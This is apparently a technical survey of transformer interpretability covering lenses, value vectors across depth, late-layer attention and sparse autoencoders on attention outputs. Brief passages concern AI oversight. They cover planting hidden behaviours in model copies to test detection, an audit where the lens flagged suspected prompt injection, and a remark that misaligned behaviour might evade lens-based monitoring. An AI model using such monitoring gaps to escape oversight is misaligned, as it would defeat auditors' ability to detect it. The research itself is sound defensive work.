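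These correlations compare only the top 50 entries in each list, so they miss words that a head suppresses, which it puts at the bottom of the ranking. In GPT-2 small, Katz and Belinkov found that a head that lowers the score of the right name ranked "Mary" last. Suppressing heads could account for part of the drop in the final layers, although the experiment doesn't test this. The normalisation also removes length, so a value vector with a length near zero gets a list that looks as definite as a long vector's. The list therefore needs to be read alongside the contribution weight.

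For a head some distance from the output, the Jacobian lens offers a way to include later layers. With normalisation left out, the value vector at position $j$ adds the following row of scores to the vocabulary:

$$a_{ij}\; v_j\, W_O\, J_l\, W_U .$$

If $J_l$ is the identity, these are the direct shares of that value vector before division by the final scale. Otherwise the row also includes the effect that reaches the output through later layers, including effects on later positions. This effect is averaged over ordinary text, so it can be wrong for a particular prompt. The tuned lens doesn't split up this way because its vector $b_l$ belongs to the residual stream as a whole, and adding it to one head's output would attribute to that head something it didn't write.

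### What becomes readable at which depth

Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key results on Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. They give depth as a percentage, from 0 for the first layer to 100 for the last. In roughly the first third of the network, the lists were mostly noise. They rarely contained the next token, and the scores were no more concentrated on a few words than random scores would be.

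From about 38% to about 92% of depth, the lists had a different character. They peaked sharply on a few tokens, and the same top token tended to persist across neighbouring positions. Many of the words were neither in the prompt nor about to appear in the output. The researchers call this band the workspace, after a theory of human consciousness in which many brain processes share a common store. The analogy isn't needed to use the measurements. (They also report a small set of attention heads that relay this content between positions.)

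In the last few layers, the lists switched to what the model was about to output. In one experiment, the model had to copy a sentence about a crookedly hanging painting while silently working out 3² − 2. At the fragment "ook" of "crookedly", the lens gave "arithmetic" and "math" in the earlier layers of the band, then "nine", then "seven". In the final layers it gave "edly", the rest of the word. Reading only the last layers at this position would miss the calculation.

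The lower boundary might be an artefact of the lens, which relies on each layer's average relation to the last layer, because early layers are far from the last one. To check, the researchers fed the model embeddings that mixed two country names and measured the activations without the lens. In early layers, the activations changed smoothly as the mixture changed. From about 38% of depth, they jumped from one country to the other when the mixture crossed a threshold. So the activations do behave differently from that depth, but the researchers say they don't know whether the early layers hold concepts in a form the lens can't read.

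The division carries over at least partly to open models. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) used similar diagnostics to identify a middle band in five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters. Gurnee and colleagues caution that the transition is more gradual in some models.

The last third of a network, where researchers often look for answers, includes both part of the band in which intermediate concepts are readable and the layers that mirror the output. In the final layers the lenses succeed almost by construction, because the model must have its next token lined up with the unembedding by then, and all three lenses converge on the model's own output. Finding "Paris" there adds little if the model then writes "Paris". A word that the model does not go on to write is more informative, and so is the depth at which the answer first appears.

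A further experiment on Sonnet 4.5 shows that the same concept can have different roles at different depths. The prompts implied a country without naming it, for example by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either that country or some other one. The researchers removed the Jacobian-lens direction for the implied country in one part of the band at a time, on 63 prompts:

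| Depth of removal | Naming the implied country | Naming a different country |
|---|---|---|
| 38–54% | almost unaffected | model wrongly gave the implied country about five times as often |
| 75–92% | less likely | implied country even less likely than before |

In the later layers, the direction for "France" makes the model more likely to say "France". In the earlier layers, the model seems to use the same direction to work out what to avoid. A lens would show "France" in both cases.

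The source position matters as well as the layer. In the final layers, the residual stream at a value vector's source position increasingly encodes a prediction of the next token. If a late head attends to "Louvre" in "The Louvre is in", the residual stream there may already favour "is" over "Paris". Lens results alone don't show how much of the earlier content remains for the value projection to use.

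### How far to trust the lists

The lens produces a ranked list of tokens for every activation, even one that holds nothing words can describe. Gurnee and colleagues say that most lists in the middle band are interpretable, but that in some cases they can't make sense of the top tokens. They also found that about 25 token directions were active at a typical position, and that together these explained at most 10% of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would. The lens therefore leaves most of the activation unexplained. Much of what it misses seems to be grammatical and bookkeeping information, judging by a separate method that splits activations into features.

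Petrowitsch and colleagues measured the noise by planting hidden behaviours in copies of Qwen3.5-4B. They took the main directions in which each copy's weights differed from the original, decoded them into words, and checked how highly a word for the hidden behaviour ranked. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave a better median rank across layers than decoding directly with the unembedding. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. A refined version helped in all 12 settings. It averages the Jacobians separately over eight clusters of similar activations and weights each cluster by how well its lists recover known intermediate concepts. Both versions gave mixed results on differences between activations.

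Given this error rate, a surprising word in a list needs to be checked by experiment. In one of Anthropic's audits, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored some fabricated search results without comment, and the lens gave "fake", "injection" and "fraud" at those results. These words suggest that the model was treating the results as an attack hidden in its input, which a reader of the transcript might have missed. Confirming this would take a test, such as removing the directions for those words and observing whether the behaviour changes. Even that test would be imperfect, because removing an approximate direction leaves part of the concept in place and may damage something else. Gurnee and colleagues recommend the lens as one auditing tool among several but do not claim that monitoring with it is sufficient, because a well-practised misaligned behaviour might never involve the concepts that the lens can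 read.

Another dispute is why the Jacobian lens does better than the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues tried versions that counted only the effect on the current position, or only the effects on later ones, and describe the results as fairly consistent. The same comparison can also be read as showing that the current-position version beats the logit lens only slightly on the test sets, so that most of the gain comes from counting later tokens, more than from correcting the coordinates. The two readings are hard to separate with a test that counts a concept as found if it appears at any layer, because the logit lens can match the Jacobian lens in the later part of the band.

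An independent attempt to reproduce the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 small and medium scored each lens by how highly it ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Gurnee and colleagues had reported the same weakness in Claude, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, so this result is less damaging than it seems. The Jacobian lens also did worse on the tokens one to five places ahead, which is more of a concern because counting later positions should have helped there. However, the attempt did not test whether the lens finds intermediate concepts, which is its purpose. The models were also very small by current standards, and Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether small models have a readable band of middle layers.

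The GPT-2 experiments are more useful as a warning about how to score a lens. GPT-2's final normalisation adds a learned bias, and its contribution to each token's logit has a correlation of about 0.66 with the token's log frequency. A lens can therefore look accurate by ranking common tokens highly for every activation. In one variant, the experimenter kept only the largest 1% of the entries of $J_l$, and the lens then seemed to win at 7 of the 11 layers. But across all 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all generic filler. The remaining entries came from two of GPT-2's rogue dimensions. Counting the different top tokens a lens produces is an easy way to catch this failure.

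Another limit is that each lens can return only single tokens from the vocabulary, and many concepts take several. When Sonnet 4.5 read e-mails that gave it material for blackmail, the Jacobian lens could show only the fragment "black". A phrase's individual tokens do not identify it either, since "black" could begin "black hole" or "black coffee", and adding the directions for "black" and "hole" gives the same result in either order.

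Gurnee and colleagues' first remedy, the template lens, starts from a list of about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, a model writes short passages that stop just before the word would appear, and the researchers average the activations at the last position. The direction for the word is

$$t_w = (\mu_w - \mu)\,(\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1} ,$$

where $\mu_w$ is that average, $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. This lens works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, whereas the Jacobian lens gets much worse as words get longer. But it reflects what tends to accompany a word, and like the tuned lens it sometimes jumps to the answer too early.

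Gong and colleagues avoid a fixed word list. Their Concept Lens takes promising first tokens from an existing lens, asks the model to complete them into phrases given the original prompt, and scores each phrase against the activation. To score a phrase, it places the phrase in a standard sentence and records the activations that follow. They tested the method on 2,400 prompts with a known multi-token intermediate concept and averaged the results over five models. When the Jacobian lens supplied the first tokens, the concept was among the top ten entries at some layer of the middle band in 36.6% of cases. With the R-lens, another single-token lens, the figure was 54.5%, compared with 21.7% for the template lens. The main obstacle was finding the right phrase. When the researchers added it to the candidates themselves, it reached the top ten in 80.2% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the model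 and the lens.

The candidate phrases come partly from the prompt, so a plausible one may reflect the prompt as much as the activation. Given the prompt and the correct first token, the models completed the concept correctly 89.9% of the time without access to the activation. The scoring step therefore has to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the activation. Interventions in the same paper support this step, since swapping one concept's derived direction for another's shifted the models' answers towards those that fit the new concept.

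## What value vectors carry in early, middle and late layers

A lens decodes the whole residual stream, but an attention head passes on only the part that its value projection keeps. That part changes with depth as earlier layers add to the stream.

In the first layer, a token's value vector is the same in every text because the layer's input carries no context. The vector can still reflect the contexts the token usually appears in, because training shapes both the embedding and the value projection. In *Neural Language Models Learn the Contextual Distributions of Dependency Structures*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on an artificial language in which two classes of token differed only in which three-token pattern they appeared with. The first-layer value vectors eventually formed a separate cluster for each class. In a control language without that difference, the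 clusters did not separate even after 15 times as much training.

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how much the context in value vectors matters in the last third of a network. In one, late value vectors summarised a whole text better than hidden states (the residual stream between layers) did. In the other, small models predicted text slightly better when their late value vectors depended only on the token.

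### Late value vectors as summaries of a text

Zhang and colleagues wanted a cheap way to turn a text into a single vector, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. They laid the value vectors of all heads in a layer side by side, averaged them over the $N$ tokens of the text, and then averaged over a set $S$ of layers:

$$\frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{l \in S} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{j=1}^{N} v_j^{(l)} .$$

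They first compared single layers on long documents from LongBench v2. They cut each document at a random point in its middle half, embedded the two pieces separately, and checked whether the true ending was among the 1, 5 or 10 endings closest to each beginning. Accuracy with value vectors rose steadily with depth. Hidden states pooled in the same way were more accurate only in the earliest layers, after which their accuracy fell quickly and only partly recovered.

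The next evaluation used 14 standard tasks, including retrieval, clustering, classification and judging how similar two sentences are. Each task has its own metric, and the table gives the average score out of 100.

| Embedding | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states, selected layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Hidden states, last layer, later tokens weighted more | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Value vectors, all layers | 50.07 | 49.24 |
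| Value vectors, selected layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| Hidden states with eight special prompts | 50.83 | 52.72 |

Zhang and colleagues used separate data to select layers 20 to 27 of LLaMA-2's 32 and layers 26, 27, 29, 30 and 31 of Qwen-3's 36, after finding that relying on any single layer was unreliable. In LLaMA-2, the scores rose fairly smoothly and peaked at different late-middle layers for different tasks. In Qwen-3, they rose, dipped and rose again on most tasks, and the best layer for reordering search results came much earlier than the best one for retrieval. Averaging over a broad band of layers is safer. In LLaMA-2, the first half of the layers scored 42.44, the band from 50% to 85% of depth scored 51.81, and the last 15% scored 49.42.

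Some of the gap between values and hidden states may have little to do with meaning. On SciFact, a task of finding scientific papers that bear on a claim, LLaMA-2's hidden states scored 0.26 and its value vectors 54.58. A score that close to zero suggests that something dominates the average, probably the large fixed vector at the first token, which the value projection almost entirely removes. Key vectors, which keep this fixed vector, scored only 0.93 on the same task. Leaving the first token out of the average would test this easily, but Zhang and colleagues do not report doing so.

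The averaging also depends on the arbitrary scale of raw value vectors. An equivalent model with one layer's values scaled up would give that layer more weight in the average and could score differently.

Applying the output projection removes this problem. Zhang and colleagues also added a prompt that asked the model to forecast what follows the text, and took the attention-weighted mixture of value vectors at the last token. With the output projection, Qwen-3's average rose from 45.66 to 56.84, while LLaMA-2's rose only from 54.69 to 54.98. The researchers attribute the gain to moving the mixture into residual-stream coordinates. But in Qwen-3, the version without the projection also averages the attention weights of the four heads that share each value vector, while the projected version keeps those heads separate. This could account for much of the difference between the two models.

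Hidden states are trained to predict the next token, and a probe for that task was 15 to 20 percentage points more accurate on them than on pooled value vectors. For tokens two or three places ahead, weighted value vectors did better than the last hidden state. But that comparison favours the value vectors, because their attention weights came from the later position itself and so gave the method information about that position's query.

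### Late layers whose values ignore the context

The experiments in *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* changed the architecture instead of reading a finished model. The researchers trained models with 12 layers and 135 million parameters from scratch, all with the same amount of computation. Queries and keys still came from the residual stream. In some layers, though, the value vector at position $j$ became

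$$v_j = \gamma\, e_j W_V ,$$

where $e_j$ is the normalised embedding of the token at $j$ and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. Such a value is context-free, meaning that the rest of the text has no influence on it.

The researchers varied four features of the design. The context-free vector either replaced the standard value or was added to it, and its scaling factor was either fixed or learned. The vector was either each layer's own projection of the embedding or a copy of the first layer's value vector. The change applied to the last four layers, every second layer or all 12. The researchers measured loss in bits per byte of unseen text, where lower is better.

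| Value vectors | Layers changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.854 |
| Standard, with a learned factor | last 4 | 0.858 |
| Copy of the first layer's values | all 12 | 0.872 |
| Copy of the first layer's values | last 4 | 0.849 |
| Context-free, own projection | last 4 | 0.847 |
| Context-free, own projection, learned factor | last 4 | 0.845 |
| Context-free, own projection, learned factor | every second layer | 0.849 |
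| Context-free plus standard, learned factors | last 4 | 0.845 |

Replacing the value vectors in late layers with context-free ones lowered the loss by about 1%, and adding the standard values back made no further difference. When layers used both kinds, the learned factor on the standard values fell towards zero in several layers, while the factor on the context-free values rose above 10 in the last layer. The paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of 0.002 are weak evidence.

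The result for all 12 layers explains why SVFormer, an earlier design that reused the first layer's values in every layer, did worse than standard attention. If every value vector is context-free, value composition between heads is impossible. Value Residual Learning, another earlier design, blended the first layer's values into later ones and reported gains. Neither design showed which part of the mixture mattered in the late layers.

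Since a context-free value depends only on the token, a model can store it instead of computing it. The researchers' final design, Bank of Values, gives each layer in the last third a table with one trainable value vector for each vocabulary token. They trained a 24-layer version of a 780-million-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. Its loss was 0.663, against 0.671 for standard attention. Its average score on 21 benchmarks was 0.351, against 0.334, and it did better on 16 of them.

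That comparison holds the training data constant but not the number of parameters. The eight tables, each storing 1,536 numbers for each of 32,768 tokens, contain about 403 million parameters, more than half as many as the standard model. In a shorter training run, the version that used each layer's own projection, with no tables, lowered the loss from 0.722 to 0.719 but did not raise the benchmark average (0.259 against 0.260). So the benchmark gains may come largely from the extra parameters. There is stronger evidence that late layers can work without contextual values than that they work better without them, and this evidence comes from models far smaller than current ones.

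### Why the two results are compatible

Zhang and colleagues measured what value vectors contain in trained models. The Bank of Values experiments tested whether a model needs context in its late values if it trains without it. The rest of such a network can adapt during training. It can move information between positions in the first two thirds of its layers, and it can still use context to choose where its late heads attend. The experiments did not remove context from the late values of a standard model.

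In a standard model, the early layers can write information about the company Beats Music into the residual stream at "Music", and a late head can then read it through its value projection. In a model with context-free late values, a late head's value vector at "Music" is the same as in "Sheet Music", so any information that depends on "Beats" has to reach the final position before the last third of the layers.

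The LongBench test also doesn't prove that value vectors carry context, because a text's beginning and end share names and topic words, and an average of purely context-free vectors would reflect that overlap. The rise with depth suggests that later values hold something more, but feed-forward layers can also add information to a token without using its neighbours. Testing whether late heads in a standard model depend on context requires taking the context away from them after training. A 2023 experiment came close to this.

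### Fetching a fact from the subject

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied how a model completes a sentence such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". They used the largest GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J, each with about 1,200 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly.

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" first blocked the last position from attending to earlier positions, over a window of nine layers in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle-to-upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words in earlier layers cut it by 35% to 45%. So the last position seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") before it collects anything from the subject.

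By the time the last position reads from the subject, the subject's position has accumulated a lot of information about it. In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 words that the logit lens produced for the subject's last token also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For "Iron Man", these words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". Zeroing ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at that position lowered the share by about 88%, while zeroing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%.

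Attention then does most of the extraction. In 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, at least one attention layer, usually in the upper part of the network, wrote an output whose top word under the logit lens was the model's answer. The figure for feed-forward layers was 31.3%. When the last position could not attend to the subject, the attention figure fell to 30.2%. The answer's average rank in the subject's list was about 1,000, so the heads were not simply copying the most prominent word, although the logit lens may understate what the subject's representation contains. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's token-to-token table already linked a subject token to the answer.

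In the experiment closest to the question about context, Geva and colleagues replaced the subject's residual stream in the input to later attention layers with its residual stream from an early layer. Extraction fell by up to half, so late heads in these standard models relied on what earlier layers had built up at the subject. The substitution changed the keys as well as the values, so extraction may have fallen partly because the heads no longer attended to the subject. Replacing only the input of the value projection, with the attention weights frozen, would separate the two effects.

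The Bank of Values model evidently recalls facts too, since it scored higher than the standard model on Jeopardy questions (0.254 against 0.219). Its recall must work without late value vectors that combine information from several tokens.

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) complicates the account from 2023. It finds that some heads attend to the subject and promote its attributes regardless of the question, while others attend to the relation and promote many answers of the right type. For a prompt about the country of the Colosseum, heads of the first kind might promote "Italy" along with "Rome" and "gladiator", and heads of the second kind might promote "Italy" along with "France" and "Japan". Only "Italy" gets both contributions. Reading one head's value vector would then give several associations, only one of which is the answer.

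Relations also differ in how strongly their features concentrate in individual heads. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of possible answers to a relation predicted this concentration. The division between early feed-forward layers and late attention also varies between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found that in Qwen-based ones the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the feed-forward layers.

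### Copying a name from the prompt

Factual recall draws on what the model learned in training. Copying is simpler because the answer is already in the text, which makes it easier to see which layers read that answer. In *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B prompts that named a person and then asked for the name. Three of these researchers also worked on *Bank of Values*.

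In one experiment, the last position could read the name only within a window of 8, 10 or 12 consecutive layers. The model produced the right person only with windows in the second half of the network, where success peaked around layer 20, fell around layer 24 and recovered near the end. Blocking access within a window of eight layers gave similar results. It did little harm in the first half, the most harm just past the middle and at the end, and little harm around layer 24, a gap that a result for the late layers as a whole would miss.

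This task depends on the value vectors at the name's own position. When He and colleagues blocked only the last position's attention to the name, nearly all answers were wrong, so the words after the name had not stored a usable copy of it. Adding a fitting description such as "a physicist" after "Einstein" let the model recover some answers from the description alone. A wrong profession, or the phrase "a human", helped little or not at all.

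The surrounding words still influence the copying. When the researchers stopped them from attending to the name, the model often gave another name for the same person, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five prompt formats, late layers also attended much less to the name, and the model often failed to name the right person at all. Restoring the last position's original attention weights recovered the right person in almost all cases. So in those two formats, the surrounding words affected where the late heads attended more than what they copied. Bank of Values leaves this effect intact because it changes only the values.

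### How much late attention matters

Late heads can fetch facts and names, but several studies suggest that most late attention layers do little. Csordás, Manning and Potts (*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, 2025) found that in Llama 3.1 70B, the length of each layer's output relative to the residual stream dropped sharply around the middle of the network, most of all for attention, and rose again only in the last few layers.

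They then skipped one layer at a time, at early positions only, and measured the effect on later positions. Skipping a layer in the second half had almost no effect, apart from a few layers at the very top. But skipping late layers at every position changed the model's current prediction about as much as skipping early ones. Late layers therefore mostly refine the next-token prediction at their own position. Since later positions can read earlier ones only through keys and values, late value projections seem to make little use of what other late layers have written. They could still depend heavily on what the first half wrote. These measurements come mainly from ten mathematics problems, though *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports similar under-use of depth across model sizes, training methods and tasks.

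Engineers who want smaller models have reached a similar view of late attention. Methods for dropping attention layers, or replacing them with something cheaper, consistently choose those in the later half, as *Efficient Large Language Model Inference with Neural Block Linearization* (2025) found in several models. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, removed up to 16 attention layers from five models, starting with those whose output differed least in direction from their input. These were mostly late layers. The table shows accuracy on ARC Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions:

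| Attention layers removed | Llama-3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.815 | 0.809 | 0.835 |
| 8 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.778 |
| 12 | 0.781 | 0.761 | 0.632 |
| 16 | 0.564 | 0.592 | 0.576 |

Removing feed-forward layers hurts accuracy much more than removing attention layers. Earlier work that Tropeano and colleagues cite found that removing eight attention layers from Mistral lowered its average accuracy from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight feed-forward layers lowered it to 0.534.

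However, accuracy can hide other changes from pruning. Removing eight attention layers from Llama-2 7B lowered its accuracy on a set of yes/no questions by about one point. Deleting the words that LIME, a method for explaining predictions, ranked as most important reduced the full model's confidence by 0.282 but the pruned model's by only 0.112, so the explanations had become a worse guide to what the model was using. The match between confidence and accuracy also often got worse.

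Choosing layers by how little they change the residual stream is also risky. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) proved that a layer can change its input by an arbitrarily small amount and still be essential, because later layers can amplify the change. They also removed whole layers, attention and feed-forward together, from three models. Layer 16 of the open model OLMo barely changed the direction of its input, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. Across the three models, the correlation between a layer's cosine similarity score and the accuracy lost by removing it was weak to moderate (−0.15 to −0.46). A layer's importance also depended on the task. Removing OLMo's layer 14 lowered accuracy by about 41% on a mathematics set and about 1% on a programming set.

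The effect of switching off attention in all the upper layers at once also depends on the task. In *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024), models sometimes did surprisingly well on questions about capitals, reading comprehension and news articles, but always fell to chance on arithmetic. *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for three-digit addition. Zeroing every attention layer from layer 17 onwards left accuracy essentially unchanged, while starting at layer 16 or earlier made it collapse. Llama-3 encodes a three-digit number as a single token, so the last position collects information from only a few positions and may finish sooner than in a model that reads numbers digit by digit. In that setting, value vectors above layer 16 contribute nothing necessary for the answer, even if a probe or lens can read information from them.

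## Breaking attention outputs into sparse features

A lens can return only words from the vocabulary and a probe can return only the label it was trained on, so both can miss a concept that nobody thought to test for and that no single word expresses. Reading a value vector or head activation one number at a time doesn't help, because a head's coordinates have no fixed meaning. Many researchers therefore learn a new set of directions from the activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder.

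### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that each activation is a combination of a few vectors, called features, from a large, unknown set. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) states this assumption in its study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. There can be many more features than the activation has dimensions, provided that only a few are active at a time.

An encoder turns the activation $z$ into a list of feature activations $f_r$, and a decoder turns the list back into an approximation of $z$:

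$$f_r = \max(0,\; z\, w_r^\top + c_r), \qquad \hat z = b + \sum_r f_r\, d_r .$$

Each $d_r$ is a direction of length 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_r f_r ,$$

where the first term penalises what the reconstruction misses and the second penalises heavy use of features. A common variant, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest feature activations.

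Suppose the activation is $(3, 4)$ and the dictionary has the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Activations of 3 and 4 on the first two directions reconstruct it exactly, and so does an activation of 5 on the third. The penalty is proportional to 7 for the first reconstruction and 5 for the second, so training favours the single feature.

Researchers usually name a feature by reading the texts on which it is most active. The quality of these names is limited by the quality of the dictionary. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate two concepts that always occur together in the training data.

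### Features in the attention layers of GPT-2 small

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a dictionary for every attention layer of GPT-2 small on the concatenated activations of that layer's heads. On average, 21 or fewer features were active at a time. Replacing a layer's activations with their reconstructions avoided 76% to 99% of the increase in loss caused by setting the activations to zero.

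The researchers also inspected 30 random features per layer and could interpret 80% of them overall. They could interpret 80% in layer 10 and 63% in layer 11, the last layer, but with 30 features per layer that is a difference of only five features.

A feature at this site can be traced back to individual value vectors. The head activation is a weighted sum of value vectors, so before the cut-off at zero the activation of feature $r$ at position $i$ is

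$$c_r + \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} a^h_{ij}\; v^h_j \cdot w^h_r ,$$

where $w^h_r$ is the part of the encoder vector that reads head $h$. Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. It works like direct logit attribution, with a learned feature in place of a vocabulary token.

*Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* examined a two-layer model's feature for predicting "board" when a phrase containing that word repeats. One head accounted for 94% of the variance in the feature's activation, and most of that head's contribution came from value vectors at earlier occurrences of "board". Removing the feature increased the loss, and 82% of the total increase came from positions where "board" was the correct next token.

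Kissane and colleagues also used the dictionaries to estimate that about 90% of GPT-2 small's 144 heads do at least two different things. They looked at the ten features most strongly associated with each head, and all ten were closely related in only 14 heads. For example, the features of head 2 in layer 10 suggested that it both copies digits and completes web addresses. Ablation confirmed this, since removing that head hurt both tasks more than removing any other head in the layer.

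### Where to train the dictionary

Later work suggests that the choice between looking for features before or after the output projection matters more than Kissane and colleagues thought. They expected to find the same features in both places, and their earlier post called the choice "basically a technicality".

| Training site | What it offers | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| All head activations of a layer, joined | Finds features that several heads write together, and each feature direction splits into one slice per head | Depends on the arbitrary scale of each head's coordinates |
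| One head's activation | Ties every feature to a single attention pattern | Splits up features that several heads share, and needs a dictionary for each head |
| Attention-layer output, after $W_O$ | Measures errors in the coordinates that the rest of the model reads | Feature directions no longer split by head, and many features may never activate |

Kissane and colleagues use the length of a head's slice of the feature direction $d_r$ to estimate how strongly that head writes the feature. For two heads of width 1 and the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the shares are 43% and 57%. If head 1's value projection were ten times larger and its output projection ten times smaller, the model would behave identically, but the direction would become $(6, 0.8)$ and head 1's share would rise to 88%. Multiplying each slice by its head's output projection before measuring its length would avoid this. The training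 loss also depends on this scaling, because it weights errors more heavily in heads with large coordinates.

A dictionary for a single head can't recover a feature that several heads write together, and such features seem to be common. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained thousands of very simple heads to replace the attention layer, and about 25% of these corresponded to several of the original heads.

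*Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (He, Ge and colleagues, 2024), a study of a small model that plays the board game Othello, makes the case for training dictionaries after the output projection. Attention and feed-forward layers both add to the residual stream, so dictionaries trained on their outputs share one set of coordinates. Each head's contribution to a feature can still be computed on a given input, because the layer's output is a sum over heads. Among large public collections, Gemma Scope, for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the joined head activations before the projection, while Llama Scope, for Llama 3.1 8B, uses the output after it.

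### Rules instead of example texts

The texts that activate a feature don't show why the head attended where it did. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, tried to include the attention pattern in the description. They trained a separate dictionary of 2,048 features for every head of GPT-2 small, and used existing dictionaries of 24,576 features for the residual stream that feeds each attention layer. They could then express each feature of a head as a function of input features.

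Two scores, both computed from the weights, determine this function. The value score of an input feature measures how much it raises the output feature once the head moves it. The attention score of a pair of input features measures how strongly one, at the reading position, attracts the head to the other at a source position. From these scores come three types of rule:

- A skip-gram rule promotes the output feature when one input feature appears somewhere before another. In the first layer, one output feature activates on "then" after an earlier "If".
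- An absence rule suppresses it. Another feature activates at the end of web addresses, on "com" after "://", but not if "twitter" appears.
- A counting rule depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active the more often "games" has appeared.

In the second example, the value score of "twitter" is −0.007, compared with 0.119 for "://", so the value vector of "twitter" does almost nothing to suppress the feature directly. Instead, "twitter" suppresses it mainly by attracting more attention than "://" (an attention score of 0.097 compared with 0.079), which leaves less weight for the value vector that would have activated the feature. Example texts would reveal little of this because they show only cases where the feature is active.

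To find skip-gram rules, the researchers took the 100 input features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 reading-position features with the highest attention scores. They ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs and predicted that the output feature would be active whenever any of the top pairs was present. According to the paper, about 100 rules described most features well, but it reports precision and recall only as curves and sets no threshold for "well". Later layers needed more rules and had a worse fit.

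The test was also lenient. Its positive examples were the texts that activated a feature most, and its negative examples were random texts that did not activate it. Random texts seldom resemble the pattern, so the test would rarely expose a rule that is too broad. The paper's estimates of how many features have an absence rule also vary, from over a fourth to a majority. Inserting a distracting word into real texts lowered the activations as predicted, but the researchers tried this only in the first layer.

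The rules assume that the feature that draws a head's attention to a token also supplies the content the head moves. This assumption would fail for a head that attends to the previous token because of its position and copies whatever is there.

### Why many features never activate

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, first released in August 2025, found that attention layers write into a small part of the residual stream. They measured this with the effective rank. If $\sigma_k$ is the spread of the activations along the $k$th of a set of perpendicular directions (a singular value), then

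$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_m \sigma_m}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big) .$$

Equal spread along two directions gives an effective rank of 2, while a ratio of 9 to 1 gives about 1.4.

In the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the attention output had an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096, or 62%, compared with around 90% for feed-forward outputs and the residual stream. Keeping only the strongest 39% of directions in the attention output recovered over 99% of the loss, whereas the other two sites needed more than 95%. The output projection causes much of the reduction, because it shrinks some of the directions in which the head activations vary. A dictionary trained on activations from before the projection may therefore use features on differences that barely reach the rest of the model.

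The paper's appendix contains exceptions to the pattern it calls universal. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the residual stream had a lower effective rank (990) than the attention output (1,122). The same was true of Qwen3-8B on computer code (2,000 against 2,410).

Low rank is associated with dead features, which the researchers define as features that never activate over 10 million tokens. The table shows the share of dead features in dictionaries of 32,768 features for Llama 3.1 8B.

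| Site | Effective rank | Dead, 32 active at a time | Dead, 128 active at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90.3% | 57.0% |
| Layer 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Layer 15, attention output | 2,506 | 79.9% | 25.6% |
| Layer 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 45.7% | 0.1% |
| Layer 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70.5% | 39.0% |
| Layer 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% |

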